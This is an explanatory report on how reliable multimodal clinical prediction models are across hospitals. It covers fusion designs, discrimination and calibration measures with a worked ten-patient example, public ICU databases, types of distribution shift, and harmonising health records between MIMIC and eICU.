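# Reliability of multimodal clinical prediction models across hospitals and patient populations

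## What multimodal clinical prediction models are and how their reliability is measured

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease now or to have an event, such as death, later. Older models use a regression equation with a few inputs, such as age and blood pressure. A multimodal model combines several types of data, or modalities. These may include structured data from the electronic health record (EHR), such as vital signs, laboratory values, medicines and demographics. They may also include biosignals such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, or images such as chest X-rays.

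Developers combine modalities because each carries information that the others lack. Schouten, Nicoletti and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine*, reviewed 432 papers and found that multimodal models outperformed single-modality ones by an average of 6.2 percentage points of AUC (also called AUROC, a measure of ranking defined below). Journals probably favour studies in which combining modalities helped, so the true average gain may be smaller. Few developers have tested such models outside their own hospital.

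### From one patient to one risk

A multimodal clinical prediction model might estimate the risk that a 68-year-old woman with pneumonia, who has spent 24 hours in an intensive care unit (ICU), will die before she leaves the hospital. Its inputs would be her hourly vital signs and laboratory values, a ten-second ECG and a chest X-ray. Three published designs together cover every step from these data to a risk estimate, but none takes all of these inputs.

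Her measurements arrive at irregular times. Mamandipoor, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and external validation of a multimodal artificial intelligence mortality prediction model*, group such measurements into one-hour bins and average each bin. If a bin is empty, they carry the last value forward, for up to 12 hours for most variables, and then use the average from the training data. They also add a yes/no marker that separates real values from filled-in ones. The resulting table has one row per hour and goes into an encoder, the part of the model that turns one modality into a list of numbers. Their encoder for this table is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that works through a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary.

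The ECG needs a different encoder because twelve leads sampled 500 times a second for ten seconds give 60,000 voltages. *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms* (Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff, 2024) uses a structured state space model, a type of network suited to long signals. For the X-ray, *MedFuse* (Hayat, Geras and Shamout, 2022) uses a convolutional network, which detects local visual patterns, to convert an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 512 numbers.

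The model now holds three lists of numbers for the same woman. The simplest way to combine them is to join them end to end. A last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a single value *z*, which it converts to a risk between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z^). If *z* is −1.1, her risk of death is 25%. The value *z* is the log-odds of death, the natural logarithm of risk/(1 − risk), which is also used in the calibration measures below. In training, an algorithm compares the predicted risks for thousands of earlier patients with their actual outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

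The same design can be trained to predict other outcomes. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues trained theirs to predict 15 kinds of deterioration in emergency patients, including mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. The average AUROC across the 15 was 0.837 with routine clinical data, 0.857 with the ECG waveform alone and 0.912 with both. The routine-data model used decision trees and the combined model was a neural network, so the difference between their AUROCs reflects both the value of the ECG and the effect of changing the method.

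Every input to a clinical prediction model must be available at the time of prediction. Hayat and colleagues predict death from the first 48 hours of records but pair those records with the last X-ray of the ICU stay, which may have been taken well after the 48 hours. A model at the bedside could not use a later image, so the reported accuracy may be higher than the model would achieve in practice.

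Early fusion combines the inputs before a shared model processes them. Joint fusion combines representations learned by separate encoders, as in the woman's case. Late fusion combines predictions, for instance by averaging the risk predicted from the ECG with the risk predicted from the X-ray. Papers use these labels differently. Schouten and colleagues call joint fusion "intermediate" and found it in 79% of the papers they reviewed. Hayat and colleagues use "early" for a baseline that combines the outputs of frozen, pre-trained encoders, which this report would call joint fusion.

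### Measuring ranking, risks and alarms

Ten invented patients, two of whom died, are enough to illustrate the main measures. For every patient, Model B's predicted odds of death are six times Model A's.

| Patient | Outcome | Risk from Model A | Risk from Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | Survived | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | Died | 30% | 72% |
| 4 | Survived | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | Survived | 15% | 51% |
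| 6 | Survived | 10% | 40% |
| 7 | Survived | 10% | 40% |
| 8 | Survived | 5% | 24% |
| 9 | Survived | 5% | 24% |
| 10 | Survived | 5% | 24% |

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two deaths and eight survivors make 16 pairs. Both models order every pair correctly except patients 2 and 3, so both have an AUROC of 15/16, or 0.94.

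AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends only on the top of the list. It is commonly approximated by going down the ranking, calculating at each death the share of patients so far who have died, and averaging those shares. Here they are 1/1 at patient 1 and 2/3 at patient 3, which average to 0.83. Guessing would give about 0.20, the death rate. Because AUPRC depends on the death rate, it is hard to compare between hospitals. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, advise against it for this reason and because it does not directly count the patients whom a model correctly leaves unflagged.

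Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Model A's predicted risks add up to 2.0 deaths, the number that occurred, while Model B's add up to 5.1. The calibration intercept is the constant that, when added to every patient's predicted log-odds, makes the expected number of deaths match the observed number. It is 0 for Model A and −1.79 (−ln 6) for Model B. A negative intercept means that predicted risks are too high on average, and a positive one means that they are too low.

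The calibration slope describes the spread of the predictions. An analyst fits the equation

log-odds of outcome = α + β × predicted log-odds

and reads off β, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and α at zero, patients with a predicted risk of 90% in fact die 75% of the time, and those at 10% die 25% of the time. Intercept and slope catch different faults. Model B has the same slope as Model A, because adding a constant to everyone's log-odds leaves the spread alone. Even good values of both can hide errors in part of the range, which is why Van Calster and colleagues regard the calibration plot, a graph of observed frequency against predicted risk, as the main tool.

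The Brier score and log loss reflect both ranking and calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival. It is 0.090 for Model A and 0.185 for Model B. Predicting 20% for all ten patients would score 0.16, so Model B does worse than this constant prediction despite its excellent ranking. Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It is 0.30 for Model A, 0.55 for Model B and 0.50 for the constant prediction. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A patient who dies after a prediction of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, compared with 1.2 after a prediction of 30%.

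Alarms require a threshold. Suppose that staff receive an alert for any risk of 25% or more.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who trigger an alert. Both models reach 2 of 2.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who trigger none: 7 of 8 for Model A, 3 of 8 for Model B.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that prove right: 2 of 3 for Model A, 2 of 7 for Model B.

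PPV also depends on how common the outcome is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Van Calster and colleagues use ADNEX as an example, a model that distinguishes malignant from benign ovarian tumours before surgery. They tested it on 894 women, 49% of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 95% of the cancers, and 72% of the women it flagged had cancer. If only 5% of the women had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 12%.

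Unlike these measures, net benefit is meant to show whether the alarms are worth having. It subtracts false alarms from true ones, giving each false alarm a weight set by the risk threshold for acting. Someone who acts at a risk of 25% accepts three false alarms per true one, so each false alarm counts as a third of a true one. Per ten patients, net benefit is 2 − 1/3, or about 1.7, for Model A and 2 − 5/3, or about 0.3, for Model B. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the same guidance, lists four essentials for any report: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event.

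### How good ranking hides wrong risks

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then qualify for cancer surgery. In the actual ADNEX results, AUROC was 0.91 and the calibration slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, yet 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted. Correcting the intercept and slope brought the predicted risks close to the observed frequencies but left AUROC unchanged, because the patients stayed in the same order.

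The ICU model of Mamandipoor and colleagues is a stronger case. On data from MIMIC-III, a Boston database described below, the version with structured data reached an AUROC of 0.916 and a Brier score of 0.191. About 7.2% of the patients died, and predicting 7.2% for everyone would have given a better Brier score, about 0.067. The likely cause is that the developers both oversampled the patients who died and gave their errors extra weight, to keep the few deaths from having too little influence on training. Either step raises the predicted risks while largely preserving their order. The same training method on the newer MIMIC-IV data gave a Brier score of 0.064, close to the roughly 0.059 of a constant prediction, so the size of the error was hard to foresee.

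Such faults can also exaggerate the benefit of adding modalities. Among 9,881 patients with all data types, the Brier score fell from 0.374 for time-varying records alone to 0.173 when the developers added the other modalities. Predicting a 50% risk for every patient scores 0.25 in any group, so the records-only model must have given badly inflated risks. AUROC rose only from 0.874 to 0.891. Most of the fall in the Brier score therefore probably came from better-scaled risks, with a modest amount of new information about who would die.

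### Kinds of validation, and what reliability means here

Internal validation tests a model on held-back patients from the same population as the training data. Hayat and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned 70% of their patients to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to the final test. Temporal validation uses later patients from the same hospital. External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from hospitals that took no part in its development. Some papers use "external" more broadly. Van Calster and colleagues include validation on a different time period, and Mamandipoor and colleagues apply the term to Boston patients from 2020 to 2022, which is temporal validation as defined here. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) adds internal-external validation, in which developers with data from several hospitals leave out each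 one in turn, train on the rest and test on the one left out.

Here, a reliable model is one whose performance holds across hospitals, patient groups, time and repeated training runs. Performance includes calibration and alarms as well as ranking. Repeated runs matter because training starts from random weights and processes patients in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The usual confidence intervals don't measure this variation. All three ICU and emergency studies above computed theirs by resampling the test patients, which measures only how much the result depends on which patients were in the test set.

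### The public databases behind the evidence

Much of the research on these models relies on four public databases, two of which come from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

| Database | Source and years | Size | Structured records | Clinical notes | Chest X-rays | 12-lead ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Boston, 2001–2012 | 53,423 hospital admissions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
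| MIMIC-IV | Boston, 2008–2022 | 94,458 ICU stays | Yes | Linked | Linked | Linked |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | Over 200,000 unit stays | Yes | No | No | No |
| HiRID | Bern, 2008–2016 | Almost 34,000 ICU admissions | Yes | No | No | No |

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital and cover some of the same years, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other hospitals. MIMIC-IV's strength is its links to companion datasets, which include 377,110 chest X-ray images and 331,794 discharge summaries, according to Brown University's *mimic iv* guide. *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) adds about 800,000 ten-second ECGs from nearly 160,000 patients, but their time stamps may be well off because most of the machines' clocks were not synchronised.

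Linking also changes which patients are in the data. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) caution in *MIMIC-IV* that the X-rays cover only 2011 to 2016 and only patients who came through the emergency department. Mamandipoor and colleagues began with 60,087 MIMIC-IV patients, of whom 46,765 had notes and 9,881 had both notes and X-rays. A model trained on patients with both learns from an unusual sixth of the original group. To protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a random amount and released only a three-year band for the true dates, so temporal validation can compare bands but not single years.

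The eICU database is the broadest of the four. It covers 335 units and more than 139,000 patients, according to PhysioNet, the archive that hosts it. It holds vital signs, care plans, severity scores, diagnoses and treatments (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). Its *Release notes* mention a table named "note", but Mamandipoor and colleagues treat the database as having no clinical notes.

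*HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset* (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) provides most bedside measurements every two minutes, with all free text removed. Each admission has a new patient number, so researchers cannot ensure that a patient's repeat stays all fall in either the training set or the test set. An internal test on HiRID may therefore slightly overestimate a model's performance.

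These contents determine which tests are possible. *MedMod* (Elsharief, Shurrab and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of five prediction tasks built from records and chest X-rays. All its patients come from Boston, as do those in the studies by Hayat and colleagues and Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues. Mamandipoor and colleagues tested their model on eICU and HiRID, but could test only the version that uses structured records. The version with notes and X-rays has results from only one hospital.

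## Describing how the target hospital differs from the development hospital

Developers train a model on data from one hospital, the development hospital, and may then offer it to a target hospital whose data differ. Any such difference is called a distribution shift, and the right remedy depends on its cause. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented sepsis model that loses accuracy at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution there. They try importance weighting, a standard correction that gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but accuracy hardly improves. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the team should have calibrated the measurements instead.

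### A formula for how a hospital's data arise

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, write a hospital's data as a chain of probabilities. S is the patient's disease state, which nobody observes directly. B stands for background factors that exist before the disease, such as age, and D for the physiology that disease and background shape together. X is what the modalities record, and Y is the recorded outcome. Their chain has no term for the choice of tests, which also varies between hospitals. With O for the set of modalities that clinicians order, the chain becomes:

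P(S, B, D, O, X, Y) = P(S, B) × P(D | S, B) × P(O | S, B, D) × P(X | B, D, O) × P(Y | S, B, D)

The bar means "given", so P(D | S, B) is the probability of a certain physiology in a patient with a given disease state and background. P(X | B, D, O) contains one term for each modality ordered. Any factor can change between hospitals while the others stay the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro et al., 2020) names most of these possible changes.

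| Step | Term in Castro and colleagues | What a change damages first |
|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Population or prevalence shift | Calibration, ranking or both |
| How disease shapes physiology | Manifestation shift | The learned link between signs and disease |
| Which modalities clinicians order | None | The treatment of absent tests |
| How each modality records the patient | Acquisition shift | The encoder for that modality |
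| How the hospital defines the outcome | Annotation shift | The meaning of the predicted risk |

A change in the first row is a selection shift. A change in how devices or staff record inputs or outcomes is a measurement shift. Butler and colleagues, citing earlier work by Subbaswamy and Saria, say this kind of causal account is useful because developers can work out the effects of a shift before they observe it.

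### What each change does to a model

The effect of a selection shift depends on whether the inputs are causes or effects of the outcome, according to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024). In diagnosis, most inputs are effects, such as chest pain from a heart attack. If only the frequency of the disease differs, sick patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy ones. AUROC therefore stays the same, but the predicted risks are wrong. For example, if the disease affects 10% of patients at the development hospital and 30% at the target, every patient's log-odds should rise by 1.35, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has an actual risk of 49%.

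In prognosis, many inputs, such as age, are causes of a later event, such as death. If only the mix of patients differs between hospitals, each predicted risk stays correct but AUROC changes. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that gives half of a hospital's patients a 10% risk of death and the other half a 50% risk has an AUROC of 0.74. At a hospital where 95% of patients belong to the 50% group, the same correct predictions give an AUROC of 0.54.

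Van Amsterdam checked the theory on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUROC was 8.2 times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data did not include calibration. An ICU mortality model mixes the two cases, because a patient's age contributes to her risk of death, while her fast heart rate and the shadow on her X-ray are effects of her pneumonia. Neither guarantee covers such a model, and both can fail when unrecorded risk factors differ between hospitals.

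A change in how disease shapes physiology is harder to correct for. Butler and colleagues consider a country that widens its lung cancer screening, so that doctors find more tumours early and fewer patients with the diagnosis have lost weight. A model that learned to rely on weight loss would miss many of these patients, and raising or lowering every predicted risk would not restore the information that weight loss used to provide. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for this kind of shift without strong assumptions about its form.

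The data also reflect clinicians' habits in ordering tests and treatments. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied a mortality model on records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the number of blood tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of clotting, changed. AUROC among patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Treatment policy can also mislead a model. Some clinics prescribe the dementia drug donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a model trained there would learn to associate the drug with severe dementia soon afterward. That model would overestimate risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs of dementia.

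Differences in recording can arise from people as well as machines. Two clinicians may give the same patient different scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside measure of consciousness. One hospital may weigh and measure its patients while another asks them for their weight and height. The resulting error enters through the encoder for the affected modality and, in a joint-fusion model, carries through to the predicted risk. An error whose form is known may be simple to correct. In recordings of brain activity, for example, a drifting reference voltage affects neighbouring electrodes almost equally, so subtracting one electrode's signal from its neighbour's removes most of the drift.

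The definition of the outcome can change. Sepsis-3 replaced the signs of inflammation in the Sepsis-2 definition with signs of organ dysfunction, so the two definitions label different patients. COVID-19 had no specific ICD-10 code until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on old labels still predicts the old condition, so testing it against new labels mixes the model's errors with differences caused by the new definition. The only remedy may be to relabel some patients by hand.

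Data alone often cannot show which step has changed. If patients with identical inputs have a higher risk at the target hospital, the disease may behave differently there, an unrecorded factor may be more common, or the hospital may admit patients differently. Two shifts can also occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model trained on research scans, taken mostly from younger men with a high-resolution scanner, but meant for ordinary clinics that have older scanners and a different mix of ages. When age and image quality vary together, a model may learn to predict cancer from image quality, which is an example of a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

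### How shifts act on several modalities

Modalities can shift separately, as when a new X-ray detector changes the images but not the ECGs. The image encoder may then fail while the others still work. Patient selection usually affects all modalities together, since a hospital with older patients will have different X-rays, ECGs and laboratory values. *Multimodal domain adaptation under label shift and blockwise missing modalities* (2026) addresses hospitals that lack whole modalities and also differ in disease prevalence. How often an X-ray finding accompanies a certain laboratory value then depends partly on each hospital's prevalence, so pooling their data can produce poorly calibrated risks at the target hospital.

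Several modalities can also share one shortcut. Zhu and colleagues give the example of assessing Alzheimer's disease with a brain scan and a memory test. Even in healthy people, the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, shrinks with age and memory scores fall. If a study enrols older patients and younger healthy volunteers, both modalities will separate the groups partly by age. A doctor would normally be more confident when the scan and the memory test agree, but here their agreement may only reflect the patient's age.

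### A worked example of reversed enrolment

Zhu and colleagues give a simple model in which the errors can be calculated exactly. In a population of 1,000 people, half are sick (S = +1) and half are well (S = −1). Half are old (B = +1) and half are young (B = −1), and age is unrelated to the disease. The development hospital enrols 90% of people who are either old and sick or young and well, but only 10% of the others. The target hospital does the reverse.

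| Group | Enrolled at the development hospital | Enrolled at the target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Old and sick | 225 | 25 |
| Old and well | 25 | 225 |
| Young and sick | 25 | 225 |
| Young and well | 225 | 25 |

The physiology is the same everywhere: D = S + B + noise, where the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues calculated the errors of the first and third rules below, and the errors of the other two follow from the same assumptions.

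| Rule for calling a patient sick | Error at the development hospital | Error at the target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| B is positive | 10% | 90% |
| D is positive | 5% | 45% |
| D − B is positive | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| D − B, adjusted for the link between age and disease | 1.2% | 6.7% |

The first rule classifies every old patient as sick. It is correct for 450 of the 500 patients at the development hospital but only 50 of the 500 at the target hospital. If an X-ray encoder and a records encoder had both learned to detect only age, their predictions would agree for every patient but be wrong for 90% of patients at the target hospital.

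Using only physiology does not protect a model from differences between hospitals. An old, healthy patient and a young, sick one both have a D of about 0, so the second rule does no better than chance on such patients, who make up 10% of patients at the development hospital and 90% at the target. The third rule subtracts B from D, which leaves S plus noise, so it fails only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction. This happens 2.3% of the time at either hospital.

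The fourth rule uses the link that the third discards. At the development hospital, an old patient has 9:1 odds of being sick before anyone looks at D. Given these odds, the best rule is to call old patients sick when D − B is above −0.27 and young patients sick when it is above +0.27. Its error is 1.2% at any hospital that selects patients as the development hospital does, about half that of the third rule, but 6.7% under reversed enrolment. The fourth rule has the lower error as long as at least about 75% of the target's patients are either old and sick or young and well. Zhu and colleagues saw the same trade-off in simulations of their training method. When the link was stronger in the target than in the training data, the AUROC for disease state in two settings was 0.995 and 0.984 without the correction, and 0.880 and 0.870 with it.

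The third rule is safe only against changes in selection. If the target's device read one unit too high, the rule's error would rise from 2.3% to 25%, because half of the healthy patients would appear sick. The rule also requires exact knowledge of how age affects physiology, which no real developer has. Removing age does not solve the problem either. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* points out that background factors in medicine are often real causes of the outcome, so forcing a model's predictions to be independent of them can discard valid information.

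### Checks that need no outcomes

A hospital considering a model usually has input data for recent patients long before it has reliable outcomes. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, found that comparing the settings and the mix of patients is a widely recommended first step. Before making this comparison, staff should confirm that each variable is defined the same way at both hospitals. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on Boston patients and tested them on eICU. He had to drop ventilation status, because he could not establish a comparable definition in eICU, and the Glasgow Coma Scale, because the databases coded it differently.

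A short table of patient characteristics is not enough to describe how the target hospital differs from the development hospital. Pike's 7,762 training patients and 43,878 eICU patients both had a median age of 66, and their death rates were similar, at 12.9% and 12.3%. Even so, a model based on trends in vital signs and laboratory values had an AUROC of 0.870 on later Boston patients and 0.819 on eICU patients.

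**Standardised differences.** For each variable, the analyst divides the difference between the two hospitals' means by a typical standard deviation:

standardised difference = (mean at target − mean at development) / √((SD² at target + SD² at development) / 2)

For a yes/no variable with frequency *p*, the mean is *p* and SD² is *p*(1 − *p*). Larger samples tend to make the p-value for a real difference smaller, but they do not by themselves make the standardised difference larger. A common rule of thumb is to investigate any standardised difference above 0.1 in either direction. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) provide example data in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*. They developed a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, on 1,295 patients in primary care and tested it on three other groups. D-dimer was abnormal in 69%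 of the development patients and 52% of a hospital group, a standardised difference of −0.35. Cancer was present in 6% and 13% respectively, a standardised difference of 0.24.

**A classifier can test whether the hospitals' patients are distinguishable.** Single-variable comparisons miss differences in how variables combine. Debray and colleagues therefore pool the patients from both samples and fit a "membership model" that predicts which sample each patient came from. Its AUROC is 0.5 if the samples are indistinguishable. For their three test groups, the AUROC was 0.56, 0.71 and 0.68. Their model includes the outcome, which must be left out when the target hospital has no outcome data. The analyst should also remove hospital codes and other labels that identify the hospital, and measure the AUROC on patients who were not used to fit the model.

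In the enrolment example, half of the patients at each hospital are old, so a classifier with age alone would score 0.5, but one that also had D would reach about 0.90. For a multimodal model, it makes sense to run the classifier on each encoder's output separately and then on all the outputs together. If only the combined version can tell the hospitals apart, they differ in how the modalities relate.

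Some variation is normal even within one hospital. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, measured this variation by drawing 20 batches of 5,000 images from their reference hospitals and comparing each batch with the full set. They expressed every difference at a new hospital as a multiple of this normal variation.

Staff can compare how often the two hospitals order each modality and each important test, using the share of patients who receive it, the number per patient-day and the time to the first one. The comparison should be among patients of similar age and severity, since a hospital with sicker patients will order more tests under the same policy. Large gaps that remain suggest a difference in practice, which clinicians at the two hospitals can often explain. Staff should also ask these clinicians about monitors,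 scanners, laboratory methods and admission rules.

Developers can also run the unchanged model at the target hospital and compare its predicted log-odds with those from the development hospital. Debray and colleagues compare the mean, which indicates how severe the patients' condition appears to be, and the standard deviation. A wider spread usually makes patients easier to rank. For images, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) combines a model's predictions with the output of an encoder trained without labels. This method distinguishes changes in disease frequency, changes in image appearance and mixtures of the two in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

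### Why detectable differences and harm can come apart

Guan and Zhou tested an unchanged tumour-recognition model on tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those of the reference hospitals. On two standard measures of distance, both hospitals were about 25 times as far from the reference as normal variation would explain. AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the second. On a third measure, the second hospital was twice as far from the reference as the first, even though AUROC fell only at the first.

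A target hospital's patients can differ detectably from the development hospital's without making a model less accurate, because the model's overall error is the average of its error rates in different patient groups, weighted by each group's share of patients. Suppose a model errs for 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of older ones. If the development hospital has equal numbers of each, the overall error there is 10%. At a target hospital where 80% of patients are under 65, any classifier comparing the two hospitals' patients would detect the change, but the error falls to 7%. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports four datasets with detectable but harmless changes, including one on hospital readmission of people with diabetes. Every standard detector separated the old data from the new with an AUROC of at least 0.9, while accuracy changed by less than the 4.84 percentage points that the study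 counted as harmful.

Some methods are designed to estimate a model's error at the target hospital directly from unlabelled patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tests such estimates by training a model at one eICU hospital and applying it at others with different patient populations. In some of the experiments the outcomes are simulated, so the true error is known. These methods are more informative than a statistical distance between hospitals, but they generally rely on the assumption that patients with the same inputs have the same risk at every hospital.

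Subasri and colleagues found that models transferred well from academic to community hospitals but not from community to academic hospitals. A membership model could not have revealed this difference, because its AUROC is the same whichever of the two is the development hospital.

When the assumption of equal risk fails, a model can cause harm even if its inputs show no visible change. The age-only rule is an extreme example: both hospitals have the same share of old patients, but the error rises from 10% to 90%. Debray and colleagues' first test group is a milder example from real data. Its patients closely resembled the development patients, and the average predicted log-odds were almost identical, at −1.72 and −1.75. Yet 16% of them had a clot, compared with 22% in the development group, so the predicted risks were too high on average. A clinic could not have detected this from the inputs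 and would have needed outcomes for its own patients.

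## Making health records comparable between hospitals

Some differences between two hospitals' data arise only because staff and software record the same facts differently. Developers can remove many of these differences before training, which is called harmonisation. They match the variables and units, align the times, agree on a definition of the outcome, decide how to fill gaps and drop whatever has no match. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) document most of these steps in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*. They trained a model to predict death in hospital, using Boston patients from MIMIC-IV who were still in the ICU after 48 hours. They then applied it without retraining to 54,696 stays at 205 eICU hospitals.

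### Variables and units

Columns with the same name may record values in different units. Some eICU hospitals reported C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in mg/dL and others in mg/L, so the same number could represent concentrations that differed tenfold. Uddin and colleagues converted each result using its reported unit, and also converted inspired oxygen from fractions to percentages. Nurses' charts stored every temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the team kept only the Celsius values.

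They checked the result by comparing each variable's coverage, number of readings per stay, and 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles between the two databases. The outer percentiles matter because having a tenth of the results in the wrong unit may barely move the median.

Records can also differ in precision. The Amsterdam ICU database groups ages and weights into bands to protect privacy, while MIMIC-III mostly holds exact values. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* gives this as a reason why a model trained on MIMIC-III ranked Amsterdam patients less well, while transfer in the other direction worked better. Developers who know that a target hospital has only bands can band their training data the same way, although this loses some detail.

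Variables also need to be scaled to comparable ranges. An earlier version of Uddin and colleagues' model scaled all vital signs and laboratory values together, so it could distinguish heart rate from oxygen saturation only by the range of values. The team then scaled each variable separately and gave it a learned label. AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.878 in the internal test and from 0.699 to 0.809 in eICU. They made both changes at once, so the contribution of each is unknown.

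Some developers also rescale each hospital's values by that hospital's mean and standard deviation. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, tried this at eICU hospitals that had not contributed training data and saw no noticeable difference in performance. Local rescaling can also remove real information. If one hospital's patients have high lactate because they are sicker, subtracting the local average hides that difference.

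### Time zero and time windows

Uddin and colleagues count time in minutes from ICU admission, which avoids problems with time zones and clock changes. The databases also store vital signs at different rates. Boston staff chart them about once an hour, while eICU stores a value every five minutes, so 48 hours of data contain about 48 readings in Boston and up to 576 in eICU. The team kept only the first eICU value in each hour. Otherwise, any input that counted readings would have differed about twelvefold for reasons unrelated to the patients.

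Laboratory tests are done less often, so Johnson, Pollard and Naumann extended their 24-hour window for these results to include the day before ICU admission. The longer window fills gaps only if the target hospital's system can retrieve results from the emergency department and the wards.

*MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), a benchmark built from Boston records, instead sets time zero at the suspected onset of sepsis. That suits research on the course of the disease, but bedside staff do not know the onset in advance, so a model for live use needs a starting point they can observe, such as ICU admission.

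Aligning times can also expose inputs that would not yet be available when the model makes its prediction. Uddin and colleagues found that their earlier model had used each patient's total length of ICU stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. Without it, AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834, although they also changed the scaling of some other inputs at the same time. They also excluded MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes, which have no time stamps and which hospitals typically assign at discharge.

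### The outcome and the patients at risk

Even death in hospital is not a fully comparable outcome, because its frequency depends on when counting starts. Mamandipoor and colleagues predicted deaths after the first 24 hours in the ICU, which occurred in 5.2% of their eICU patients. Uddin and colleagues included only eICU patients who stayed at least 48 hours, and 11.9% of them died. The rates probably differ mainly because patients who recover quickly leave early. In MIMIC-IV, 31,292 of 65,366 first ICU stays ended within 48 hours and the patient survived. A hospital that moves patients to a ward sooner will therefore have a sicker group left in the ICU at 48 hours, even if it admits the same patients.

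Sepsis is harder to define consistently across hospitals. *MIMIC-Sepsis* requires signs of infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems. The score uses the Glasgow Coma Scale to grade the nervous system, and researchers often count an unmeasured component as normal. In Uddin and colleagues' data, staff charted the coma scale in the first 48 hours for 99% of Boston stays but only 65% of eICU stays, so identical code could miss more cases of sepsis in eICU. *MIMIC-Sepsis* also accepts antibiotic treatment as a sign of infection, so a hospital that prescribes antibiotics freely may appear to have more sepsis. Clinicians at both hospitals should therefore review a sample of patients, including some the code labels as having sepsis and some it does not.

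### Filling gaps and dropping variables

Developers often choose how to fill gaps in a variable by how much of it is missing. *MIMIC-Sepsis* draws a straight line between neighbouring values if less than 5% of a variable's values are missing, uses values from similar patients if a moderate share is missing, and drops the variable if more than 80% are missing. Estimating a noon value from a straight line between readings at 10:00 and 14:00 requires the later reading, so a model predicting at noon cannot use this method. It can carry the last recorded value forward instead.

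Cut-offs for missing data can also select different variables at different hospitals. In Uddin and colleagues' data, troponin, a marker of heart damage, was available for 24% of Boston stays and 5% of eICU stays. A rule that drops variables missing from more than 80% of stays would therefore keep troponin in the Boston data but drop it in the eICU data. Developers should check how often each variable is recorded in both datasets before choosing which to include.

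Excluding patients with too little data changes the population. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, so requiring a minimum number of results selects sicker people.

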